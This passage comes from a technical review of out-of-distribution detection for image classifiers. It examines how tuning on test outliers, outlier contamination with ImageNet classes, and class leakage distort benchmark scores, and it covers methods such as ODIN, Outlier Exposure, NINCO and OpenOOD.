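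The best settings depended on the outliers. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes. Tuning on shrunken scene photographs gave a temperature of 1,000 and a shift of 0.002, while tuning on images from the other 20 classes gave a temperature of 1 and a shift of 0.0002, which is almost plain MSP. Even with the latter settings, ODIN accepted 81.1% of the 20-class outliers, compared with 84.1% for MSP. A user who doesn't know what kind of outlier to expect has no basis for choosing between the two pairs of settings.

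Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one outlier set, tested it on the others, and concluded that the choice of tuning set appears to be unimportant. Their figures support this better for some networks than for others. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, MSP accepted 39.3% of cropped LSUN scenes. ODIN accepted 8.1% when tuned on that set and 13.8% when tuned on any of the other six, so it kept most of its advantage. With a Wide ResNet, MSP accepted 35.0%, and ODIN accepted 21.8% when tuned on the set itself but 28% to 31% when tuned elsewhere, losing between about half and 70% of its gain. This was the worst case. In most other pairings, tuning on a different set raised the acceptance rate by less than three points. However, all seven sets were either noise or cropped and shrunken pictures from similar sources, so settings were more likely to transfer between them than between scenes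 and the 20 held-back classes.

Lee and colleagues criticised the tuning of ODIN on outliers because these are often unavailable in advance. But the full version of their own Mahalanobis detector has one weight per layer, which they fitted by logistic regression on validation samples. Zhang and colleagues list both detectors among the methods that their creators tuned on test samples.

The layer weights were enough to change which method performed better. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and house numbers as the outliers, ODIN rejected 86.6% of outliers at the usual threshold. The plain Mahalanobis distance rejected far fewer, but adding the layer weights alone raised its rate to 91.5%.

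Lee and colleagues report that their detector keeps its performance when they tune it on ID images alone. OpenOOD 1.5, which uses separate validation outliers, gives some reason to doubt this. Its multi-layer version of the detector had a near-OOD AUROC of 60.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.2% for the single-layer version, and did worse in all seven other standard comparisons. OpenOOD 1.5 also used different networks and code from Lee and colleagues, so the reversal can't be attributed to tuning alone.

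### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test that separates the outliers used for fitting from those used for scoring. It needs three datasets: an ID dataset, a set of validation outliers and a set of test outliers from another source. For MSP, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier on the ID dataset.
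2. Find the probability threshold that best separates ID images from the validation outliers.
3. Use that threshold to separate new ID images from the test outliers, and record the accuracy.

Shafaei and colleagues used seven image collections and two kinds of noise. They ran each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets: one in-distribution (ID) set, one outlier set for fitting, and a different outlier set for testing. They also ran each method on 46 pairs in which the same outlier set served for both fitting and testing. ID images and outliers count equally in the score, so guessing gives 50%.

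The most flexible method was an ordinary network trained to tell ID images from the validation outliers. It was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same dataset as the validation outliers, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when they came from a third dataset. In general, two-dataset tests most overestimated the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers. ODIN did best on larger images (64 or 96 pixels wide), although its average accuracy stayed below 80%.

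These accuracies are not comparable with the AUROCs reported elsewhere. MSP uses the validation outliers only to set its threshold, which researchers usually set on ID images instead. Some of the errors in this test may therefore come from a threshold that suits one outlier set but not another, and such errors would not affect AUROC. The trained network shows the effect of tuning more clearly, because it learned its whole rule from a single set of outliers.

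### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure uses known outliers to train the classifier itself. For an ID image $x$ with class $y$ and a training outlier $x'$, the loss with $K$ classes is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x').$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct class. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is smallest when the network gives every class equal probability on the outlier. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) argue that a network trained this way on diverse outliers also learns to detect kinds absent from its training data. They note that training outliers are easy to collect because diverse images and text are available in enormous quantities.

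OpenOOD 1.5 allows a test of this argument because its training and test outliers share no classes. The table shows AUROC results from Zhang and colleagues, in percent.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, Outlier Exposure | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

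On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD result of any method in the benchmark, averaging 88.3% across CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The average doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Tiny ImageNet, which resembles the training outliers. For example, a detector could average 88.3% by scoring almost 100% on Tiny ImageNet and 77% on CIFAR-10.

Outlier Exposure's gain over MSP drops from 8.0 points to 3.7 on the far-OOD sets, which look quite different from the training outliers. Several detectors that use no training outliers do better than Outlier Exposure on these sets. Nearest neighbours reached 82.4% and the relative Mahalanobis distance 82.9%, but these leads may be chance because Outlier Exposure varied by 1.5 points between runs. The method from *Generalized ODIN* has a clearer lead, at 85.7%.

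So on the two CIFAR datasets the benefit extends to unfamiliar outliers, but it is smaller for them. On ImageNet-200 the near-OOD gain is only 1.5 points, and the far-OOD result is worse than MSP's. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), which studies the technique in anomaly detection, warns that it falls short when the normal data is very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. Both conditions may apply to the near-OOD test on ImageNet-200, but subtlety doesn't explain the loss on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues know of no method of this kind that has succeeded on ImageNet-1K.

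Known outliers are still worth using when a developer can predict what kinds of outliers will appear. An app that identifies crop diseases will receive pictures of bare soil, hands and other plants, and its developer can collect thousands of them. If the test images come from the same source as the outliers the app will receive, a score on familiar outliers is the right estimate of how well the app will detect them. Shafaei and colleagues recommend gathering the widest possible variety of outliers and choosing a method that is unlikely to overfit to them. The developer would also need outliers from another source to test how the app handles unexpected images.

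### Measuring the inflation

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of a post-hoc detector's gain disappears when the detector is tested on a new outlier set. They used 11 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet and six architectures that they trained on CIFAR-100 with three random seeds each. The outliers came from OpenOOD's test collections, five for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

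They split the ID images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier set $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. The within-dataset protocol fits the detector on $A$ and $t_a$. The hold-out protocol fits it on $A$ and the corresponding halves of all the other outlier sets. Both protocols then measure AUROC on $B$ and $t_b$:

$$w(t) = \mathrm{AUROC}\big(\hat{s}_{A \cup t_a} \mid B, t_b\big), \qquad h(t) = \mathrm{AUROC}\big(\hat{s}_{A \cup \bigcup_{u \ne t} u_a} \mid B, t_b\big)$$

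Here $\hat{s}_X$ is the score fitted on the images in $X$. The inflation is the average difference over the collection $T$ of outlier sets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \big(w(t) - h(t)\big)$$

If a detector scores 95% on Textures when fitted on other Textures images and 88% when fitted on the other four sets, Textures adds a seven-point gap to this average. Neither protocol tests on images used for fitting, so memorising images can't explain the gap.

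Lee and Kang also needed a detector with nothing to tune, to show what a user could get without any outliers. They built one called VarRatio from the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c(x)$ between an image's features, scaled to length 1, and the mean of each class $c$. With high values meaning ID, it is

$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x) - \log \min_c d_c(x).$$

VarRatio gives an image a high score if it is close to some class and its distances to the different classes vary widely. It beat Mahalanobis++, which uses only the distance to the nearest class, on 16 of the 17 networks, so it is a reasonably strong baseline.

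The other detectors in the comparison learn from outliers to different degrees. The simplest has one adjustable constant. The next two combine 13 summary measures, such as the energy and the gap between the two highest logits, one with a linear rule and the other with a small neural network. The last applies a linear rule to the network's whole feature vector. The table gives average AUROC in percent and inflation in percentage points.

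| Detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.0 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.0 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.5 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.5 |
| 13 measures, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.9 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.8 |
| 13 measures, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.5 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.9 |
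| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.3 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.8 |

On ImageNet, the linear rule on all features appears to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points, but its lead shrinks to 2.5 points on a new outlier set, so about three quarters of the gain was specific to the outliers used for tuning. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1 on new outliers, so a user would have done better with no outliers.

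The effect is even larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the same linear rule accepted 5.0% of outliers under the within-dataset protocol and 35.3% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the share rose from 26.2% to 79.8%.

### Why class identity matters more than parameter count

Parameter count has some effect on the inflation, but it doesn't account for the 7.3 points in the table. A linear rule on all features has hundreds or thousands of weights, so it could overfit. To test this explanation, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary measures and enlarged the neural network that combines them. On ImageNet, going from 13 parameters to about 540,000 increased the inflation from 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the hold-out AUROC fell only from 90.15% to 89.81%.

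It matters more whether the detector's inputs identify the class an image resembles. If many Textures images lie near the class "honeycomb", for example, a detector could learn to treat closeness to honeycomb as a sign of an outlier, which would help on Textures but not on photographs of plants. None of the 13 summary measures identifies the class, so a detector that uses only those measures can't learn this shortcut.

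Lee and Kang isolated the effect by giving the same linear method two versions of the same numbers. Both contained an image's distances to every class and one measure of its overall size. The unsorted version kept each class's distance in a fixed position, while the sorted version listed the distances from smallest to largest, which hid the classes they belonged to. The method had the same number of parameters in both cases.

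Inflation was higher in the unsorted version on all 17 networks. It averaged 8.3 points unsorted and 3.1 sorted on ImageNet, and 16.8 unsorted and 6.8 sorted on CIFAR-100. Sorting, which hid the classes, therefore removed about three fifths of the inflation. The remaining inflation shows that a detector can also learn other peculiarities of an outlier set, such as how far its images typically lie from the nearest class.

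Class identity isn't always harmful, however. On ImageNet, the unsorted version had a higher average AUROC than the sorted one under the hold-out protocol (90.1% against 88.9%), though this order reversed when Lee and Kang chose the strength of the fit differently. On CIFAR-100, the unsorted version was worse, at 76.1% against 80.0%.

A second experiment compared the 13 summary measures with 13 random combinations of the features, also using a linear rule with 13 parameters. The random combinations can reveal class identity, and their inflation on ImageNet was 10.9 points, compared with 1.9 for the summary measures. They are also poor detectors, with a hold-out AUROC of 58.4%, which might explain the larger inflation. To address this, Lee and Kang compared two CIFAR-100 detectors that were almost equally good on new outlier sets. Inflation was 4.1 points for the detector without class identity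 and 16.8 points for the one with it.

For a linear rule, geometry explains the pattern. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average ID image to the average outlier in set $t$, measured so that natural variation in the features counts equally in every direction. A rule fitted on $t$ points straight along $\Delta_t$ and separates the two groups by its full length, $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$. A rule fitted on the other sets points along their average displacement, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and achieves a separation of only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$. The difference is

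$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

This is a separation in standard deviations, which Lee and Kang relate to AUROC through $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On ImageNet, the 13 summary measures had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, for a gap of about 0.18. The 13 random combinations had a shorter length, 0.55, but a larger gap, about 0.33, because their cosine was only 0.403. When a detector can't tell the classes apart, different outlier sets tend to lie in similar directions, and a rule learned on some of them carries over better to the rest.

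Across 274 combinations of ImageNet networks and inputs, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. The formula uses only the images used for fitting, so a researcher who has several outlier sets can estimate the inflation without testing on any of them. It predicts the order of the combinations more reliably than the size of the inflation, which ranged from about 0.75 to 1.7 times the predicted value.

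Fitting on more varied outliers also reduced inflation. For the unsorted distances on ImageNet, inflation fell from 13.7 points with one other outlier set to 8.3 with four. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.9 points with one to 16.8 with five. It was still falling at the largest number of sets available, which supports the advice to collect varied outliers but doesn't show how much variety alone can reduce inflation.

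### Choosing one constant on validation outliers

Most post-hoc detectors don't learn a weight for every feature. Many have one main constant, and OpenOOD provides validation outliers for choosing it. Lee and Kang tested this practice with a score that combines the nearest class distance with the variance of the distances, where a constant $\alpha$ sets the balance:

$$S_\alpha(x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x) - \min_c d_c(x)$$

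They chose $\alpha$ once, on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation, and used it for every test set. The average scores were 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.41% and 80.73% when $\alpha$ was chosen on the other test sets under the hold-out protocol, so the hold-out protocol did not inflate the average. The two scores differed by at most 0.3 points for every ImageNet network, but by 1.2 points for one CIFAR-100 architecture.

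This supports the results of papers that choose one constant on OpenOOD's validation outliers and keep it fixed. The older practice of choosing a new constant for each test set inflated results by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Those differences are small compared with the 19.8 points for a linear rule on all features, but they can change the ranking of detectors with similar scores.

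Lee and Kang note that the designated validation datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, also appear among the test sets. In their check, one of the five ImageNet test sets and one of the six CIFAR-100 test sets therefore came from the same source as the validation data. An average can hide a small advantage on a single set. If tuning added half a point on OpenImage-O alone, the ImageNet average would rise by only 0.1 points. Reporting the average with and without the designated dataset would show whether this overlap inflates a given detector's result.

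OpenOOD's setup is somewhat stricter than the one Lee and Kang tested, because its validation and test outliers share no classes. But when both come from the same collection, a detector could still benefit from recognising that collection's style.

The result also covers only one constant in one kind of score. ODIN has two constants, and the full Mahalanobis detector has a weight for every layer, which makes it more like the fitted combinations whose results were inflated. Lee and Kang did not measure the inflation from tuning the ceiling in ReAct or the share of features that ASH removes. When OpenOOD's search for constants is switched off, a detector uses default values, which its creators may have chosen while looking at the same test sets. Researchers can also try several formulas on those test sets and publish the one that scores best, and holding out a dataset afterwards can't undo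 that choice.

Choosing the constant without outliers would avoid part of the problem, but it isn't yet reliable. Lee and Kang tried a method by Mondal and colleagues that retrains the classifier on some of its classes and treats the rest as outliers. On CIFAR-100, the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen constant varied about tenfold depending on which classes were left out.

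## How many images in the ImageNet outlier sets show ImageNet classes?

Even if validation and test outliers are kept separate, a benchmark is flawed if its test outliers show classes that the classifier already knows. "Hay" is one of the ImageNet-1K classes, so a detector is right to accept a photograph of a hayfield, but the benchmark counts this as an error if the photograph comes from an outlier set. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured this ID contamination by inspecting 400 random images from each outlier set commonly used for ImageNet-1K and counting those that showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

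| Outlier set | Source of the images | Share showing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene classes from Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 2010 edition of the ImageNet challenge | 26.9% |
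| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | 43 kinds of pattern | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

The margin of error from sampling is about five percentage points for Places and about 1.5 for iNaturalist. The unclear images make little difference. Places had the most of them, and counting them all as outliers would still leave about 55% of its sample contaminated.

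### Why labels don't keep known classes out

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an ID class gets into an outlier set. The first, categorical contamination, occurs when a whole class in the outlier set matches an ImageNet class or falls inside one. In Places, "hayfield" overlaps with "hay", "cornfield" with "corn", and "lagoon" with "seashore" and "lakeshore". The Species dataset was built from species missing from ImageNet-21K, but its largest group is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a class called "mushroom".

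Incidental contamination occurs when an image's label doesn't name an ImageNet class but the image also shows one. A picture labelled "table knife" may include a plate, and the stripes in the "striped" class of Textures often belong to a zebra. Removing the four texture classes that match ImageNet classes by name (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) lowered the share of contaminated images only from 25.6% to 20.0%, so most of the contamination in Textures is probably incidental.

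Five of the sets come from ImageNet-21K, whose classes outside ImageNet-1K can still contain images of ImageNet-1K classes. Some are broader or narrower versions of an ImageNet-1K class. Others overlap with one without being above or below it in the WordNet tree that organises the classes, so the tree is an unreliable guide to what an image shows. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any dog breed in the tree, but most of its images show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class. "Alley cat" overlaps with the cat classes in the same way.

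In the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), choosing outlier classes farther from the ImageNet-1K classes in the tree did not reduce overall contamination. The easy set, which uses more distant classes than the hard set, is 53.4% contaminated, compared with 41.6% for the hard set. Distance between labels can reduce categorical contamination, but it doesn't prevent objects from ImageNet-1K classes from appearing in the background.

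Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that someone has to look at the images rather than filter them automatically, because a program that could find every ID object in a difficult set of outliers would already have solved the problem that the set is supposed to test.

The seriousness of incidental contamination depends on how an outlier is defined. One of the audit's examples is a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong network accepts the image because it detects the oranges, which are an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues count this as correct, since they require an outlier to contain no ID object at all. Zhang and colleagues define an outlier by its label, so under their definition the network failed to reject an outlier. A user who wants to know what animal is in the picture would probably agree with them. The hayfields and the mushrooms are not outliers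 under either definition, but the audit doesn't report how the 59.5% for Places divides between the two kinds of contamination. It is safest to leave images like the flying fox out of the test, because they are outliers under only one of the definitions.

### How contamination changes a score

Let $p$ be the contaminated share of an outlier set, $f$ the share of true outliers that a detector accepts, and $a$ the share of contaminated images that it accepts. The benchmark counts every accepted image as an error, so the measured FPR95 is

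$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-p)\,f + p\,a.$$

The threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ID images. If contaminated images behave like ordinary ID images, then $a = 0.95$, and a perfect detector with $f = 0$ gets a measured FPR95 of $0.595 \times 0.95$, or about 56.5%, on Places. Random guessing gets 95%, so less than 40 points separate it from a perfect detector.

Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose half the images in an outlier set are contaminated. A strong detector accepts 30% of the true outliers and 90% of the contaminated images, because it recognises most of the ID objects. Its measured FPR95 is $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.90$, or 60%. A weaker detector accepts 40% of the true outliers but only 50% of the contaminated images, because it misses many of the ID objects. Its measured FPR95 is 45%, so it appears much better.

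A detector that accepts $\Delta f$ fewer true outliers and $\Delta a$ more contaminated images than its rival looks worse whenever $p\,\Delta a > (1-p)\,\Delta f$. On Places, a 10-point advantage on true outliers disappears if the better detector accepts 6.8 points more of the contaminated images. On iNaturalist, where 2.5% of the images are contaminated, no difference in $a$ could cancel that advantage.

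The value of 0.95 for $a$ is only a reference point. ImageNet photographs usually show their object large and near the centre, but a contaminated image may show it small, half hidden or far in the background, so a detector could reasonably give the image a lower score. The penalty is therefore likely to grow as networks get better at recognising small objects, which makes a contaminated test set less suitable for future models even if it has little effect today.

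### What happened when the images were removed

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by scoring detectors on each sample of 400 images before and after removing the contaminated and unclear ones. The table shows FPR95 in percent for a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A ViT is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last column is an estimate of $a$ from the equation above, ignoring the few unclear images.

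| Outlier set | Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Estimated $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 73 |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3 | 32.0 | 76 |
| Species | MSP | 66.2 | 40.7 | 85 |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5 | 16.3 | 75 |

Both detectors were much better than their results on the original sets indicated. The Mahalanobis detector's error on Species fell by two thirds, because more than 85% of the "outliers" it had accepted showed an ImageNet class. The estimates of $a$ are all below 95%, as expected if some of the ID objects are hard to see.

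Cleaning also made the difference between the detectors clearer. On Places, Mahalanobis's lead over MSP grew from 1.2 to 7.9 points. Cleaning had a larger effect on the more contaminated sets. MSP's error fell from 51.2% to 38.5% on Textures but barely changed on OpenImage-O, from 35.2% to 36.1%.

Cleaning the sample reversed the order of MSP and relative cosine in at least one of these tests, which used ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Relative cosine compares the direction of an image's features with the average direction for each class. On the original Places sample, MSP accepted 58.3% of the images and relative cosine 59.0%. On the cleaned sample, MSP accepted 35.9% and relative cosine 30.7%. The cleaned sample has only about 150 images, so relative cosine's lead is about eight images. This confirms that contamination can hide an advantage, but it's weak evidence that relative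 cosine is the better detector on scenes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues published the 2,715 images that remained after they cleaned all eleven samples (counting the two versions of Textures as one). They recommend that anyone who still tests on an original set also report results on its cleaned sample.

### How NINCO was built

The same team compiled a new outlier set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are plants and animals from Species or iNaturalist, and the others include foods, scenes, household objects and equipment from nursing homes.

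Bitterwolf and colleagues first decided whether each class was separate from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet describes many classes with several keywords, and the researchers excluded anything that fits even one. The orangutan class, for example, lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits only the common name, but that is enough to exclude it. A northern elephant seal can be an outlier because it lacks the ears that distinguish a sea lion.

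They then inspected every image in the chosen classes themselves. Because 1,000 classes are too many to keep in mind, they displayed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each image. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they couldn't decide. They also removed images that didn't show the intended subject, such as the photos of animal tracks and remains that are common on iNaturalist. An image containing an ID object was more likely to stay in the set if the object's class wasn't among the ViT's suggestions.

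A clean outlier set can still be very hard for a detector. With a ViT, the Mahalanobis detector accepted as in-distribution 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. The seals can be told apart, since a ViT trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes identified 92% of the same photographs correctly. By contrast, the Mahalanobis detector rejected every picture in several of the plant classes.

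### Black images and stripes

NINCO comes with 17 synthetic "unit tests" of 400 images each, including plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes, and several kinds of noise. None of them resembles a photograph, and any good detector should reject them. Some could occur in practice, for instance when a camera fails or something covers the lens. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if a detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and reporting the number of failed tests separately. Averaging these results with those on photographs could hide a serious weakness on black images.

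Many detectors failed. With the ConvNeXt described above, MSP rejected every black, white and grey image, while ViM and Mahalanobis accepted all of them. With a ViT, ViM rejected every black image and accepted every white one. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, although all three are often strong on photographs. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, MSP also failed, accepting 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes. A detector that scores well on clean photographs can therefore still fail on much simpler images.

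### What NINCO can't measure

NINCO is small, with 31 to 176 images per class, so a single image in the smallest class changes that class's error rate by more than three percentage points. The NINCO paper recommends reporting the results for every class as well as the average.

The choice of classes matters more than the number of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues couldn't draw their classes at random, because there is no list of everything a classifier might encounter. They looked for classes that were varied, difficult and truly OOD, so the average acceptance rate depends on their selection. For the best combination they tested, Mahalanobis with a ViT, the rate averaged 27.5% over the 64 classes, with a standard deviation between classes of about 29 points. Another 64 classes of the same kind could easily have moved that average by seven points. Comparisons between detectors are steadier,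 because all of them are tested on the same classes.

NINCO's strict rules also exclude some images that a detector will encounter in use. The dataset has no borderline classes, such as the Sumatran orangutan, and no photographs that show a new object beside a familiar one.

### The contaminated sets in current benchmarks

OpenOOD 1.5 averages results on NINCO and SSB-hard to get its near-OOD score for ImageNet, the benchmark's most demanding result. Contamination in SSB-hard therefore affects half of that score.

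AUROC makes the size of the problem easy to estimate. If contaminated images score like ordinary ID images, a detector can only rank the two at random, which gives 50% on that part of the set. The best possible AUROC is then

$$(1-p) \times 100\% + p \times 50\%.$$

For SSB-hard, with $p = 0.416$, the maximum AUROC is about 79%, so even a detector that scores 100% on NINCO can average only about 90% on near-OOD. The contamination also shrinks the measured differences between detectors. Under the same assumption, a measured AUROC of 70% on SSB-hard corresponds to 84% on its true outliers, and a real lead of 10 points appears as a lead of less than six.

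The version of SSB-hard in OpenOOD has 980 classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues report 1,000 in the version they audited. Even if 20 fully contaminated classes had been dropped, the contaminated share would fall only from 41.6% to 40.4%, assuming classes of equal size.

The 90% limit depends on how contaminated images actually score, and OpenOOD's far-OOD results suggest it shouldn't be treated as exact. The same calculation for iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O gives a best possible average of 94.5%, or 95.4% without the four overlapping texture classes. Zhang and colleagues report 95.7% for ASH, which is above both figures, so ASH must score many of the contaminated images lower than ordinary ID images. This is plausible for a close-up of a zebra's stripes, which looks little like a normal photograph of a zebra. It's less plausible for SSB-hard, where some of the contaminated images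 are ordinary photographs of an ImageNet class, such as photographs of rainbow lorikeets, which belong to the class "lorikeet".

SSB-hard should be less contaminated when used with OpenOOD's smaller ImageNet-200 benchmark, because an image is a mistake only if it shows one of those 200 classes. MSP's near-OOD AUROC is higher on ImageNet-200 (83.3%) than on the full ImageNet-1K (76.0%). Contamination may account for some of this gap, but ImageNet-200 also has fewer classes and uses a different network.

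Papers published since the audit still use the affected sets. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) test a new logit-based detector on NINCO, ImageNet-O and a newer set, ImageNet-OOD. They state that none of these sets shares a category with the ID classes. But the audit found that a fifth of ImageNet-O's images were contaminated. Its outliers include pickles, for example, although "cucumber" is an ID class.

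*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from the network's last feature maps. The paper uses Textures to illustrate how ID images and outliers differ, and reports averages over four common ImageNet outlier sets. These are probably iNaturalist, Textures, Places and SUN, because the paper's averages for ReAct and ASH match the published ones on those sets. Its CIFAR tests also use the resized LSUN images whose artificial noise Tack and colleagues documented in 2020.

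Catalyst's best ImageNet result with a ResNet-50 is an average FPR95 of 17.0%. A detector that rejected every true outlier in the four sets and accepted 95% of the images that show an ImageNet class would average 20.8%, even if SUN contained no such images. To reach 17.0%, a detector has to reject at least 22% of the images that show an ImageNet class, and more if it accepts any true outliers. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because the known object is tiny or partly hidden. But when results are this low, a further reduction could come from rejecting more images of known classes, such as hayfields, as easily as from rejecting more true outliers, and readers can't tell which from the average.

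### Outlier classes in the data a detector was fitted on

Contamination can also occur when a class labeled OOD in the benchmark is in the data used to train the classifier or fit the detector. Training on the class as an example of outliers, as some methods did in the first version of OpenOOD, should make the test easier. If the class was instead part of the ID data, a detector should accept it, which makes the test nearly impossible to pass.

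*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a similar case with scanned documents. The detector randomly switched off parts of a network and measured how much its output changed. On a near-OOD test, its AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. The supposed outliers were memos, which someone building a hard test might choose because they resemble other documents. But "memo" was one of the classes the network had been trained on, and the data used to fit the detector also included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 55.5% to 93.7% on the same test, so the fault was in the test rather than in one unusual detector.

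Balachandran derives a diagnostic from this case. It compares ordinary detectors with a linear classifier trained on labels to separate the supposed outliers from the ID data. A network has learned to separate its training classes, so for a leaked class the linear classifier is almost perfect, even though the detectors do badly. For a new class that is merely difficult, neither should do well. In a test with newsgroup posts, where posts about Mac hardware were the new class, the detectors had an AUROC of 51% to 60% and the linear classifier reached only 88.2%. The diagnostic reports a leak when the linear classifier's AUROC is close to 100% and the best detector's is below 65%.

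To validate the diagnostic, Balachandran created 20 cases with a deliberate leak and 32 without one, using two architectures and the two CIFAR datasets. It caught 18 of the 20 leaks and raised one false alarm. The 52 cases come from only four trained networks, so they are not fully independent. Among 24 standard pairs of ID and outlier datasets, the diagnostic flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair and not to a leak. The usual practice of taking outliers from another dataset therefore seems to avoid this fault. The risk is greater when researchers divide a single dataset into known and unknown classes.

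Dividing a dataset can cause trouble even when no class leaks. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied anomaly detectors that see nine unlabelled classes as normal data and have to detect the tenth. They measured how thoroughly the classes mix by finding each image's $k$ nearest neighbours and counting those from a different class:

$$L_k = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m}{k\,m}$$

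Here $m$ is the number of images, and $d_i$ is how many of the $k$ neighbours of image $i$ belong to another class. The authors call this quantity class leakage, but it measures overlap between classes, not misplaced images. With ten equally common classes, neighbours chosen at random would give 0.9.

When Ascárate and colleagues compared raw pixels, the value was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. Averaged over three detectors, 3% of the held-out Fashion-MNIST classes had an AUROC below 50% (worse than chance), compared with 43% of the CIFAR-10 classes. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would worsen the results for the other classes, and a user doesn't know in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. Half of the CIFAR-10 classes fell below chance even when a network trained without labels compressed the images first.

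These results apply to detectors trained without class labels. A classifier's features keep its training classes much further apart, so this kind of overlap should affect the post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD less. Balachandran also tried the overlap measure on the 52 test cases, and it separated leaked from clean ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 52%). The leaked classes formed their own clusters, with few neighbours from other classes, so a benchmark can pass a check for overlap and still contain a leak.

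Most of NINCO's 64 outlier classes overlap with a class in ImageNet-21K, so a network pre-trained on that larger dataset may already have been trained on labeled images of similar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared classes with and without such an overlap and found that pre-training didn't help noticeably more on the overlapping ones. Earlier training on similar classes therefore doesn't seem to explain why networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K do well on NINCO.

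## Do detectors respond to new classes or to a change in image style?

Removing known classes from an outlier set does not remove covariate shift. Most outlier sets come from collections other than ImageNet, so their images also differ in style, which here includes framing, sharpness, and whether the image is a photograph or a drawing. A detector could score well by telling the sources apart, as the smoothness statistic did on the badly resized images.

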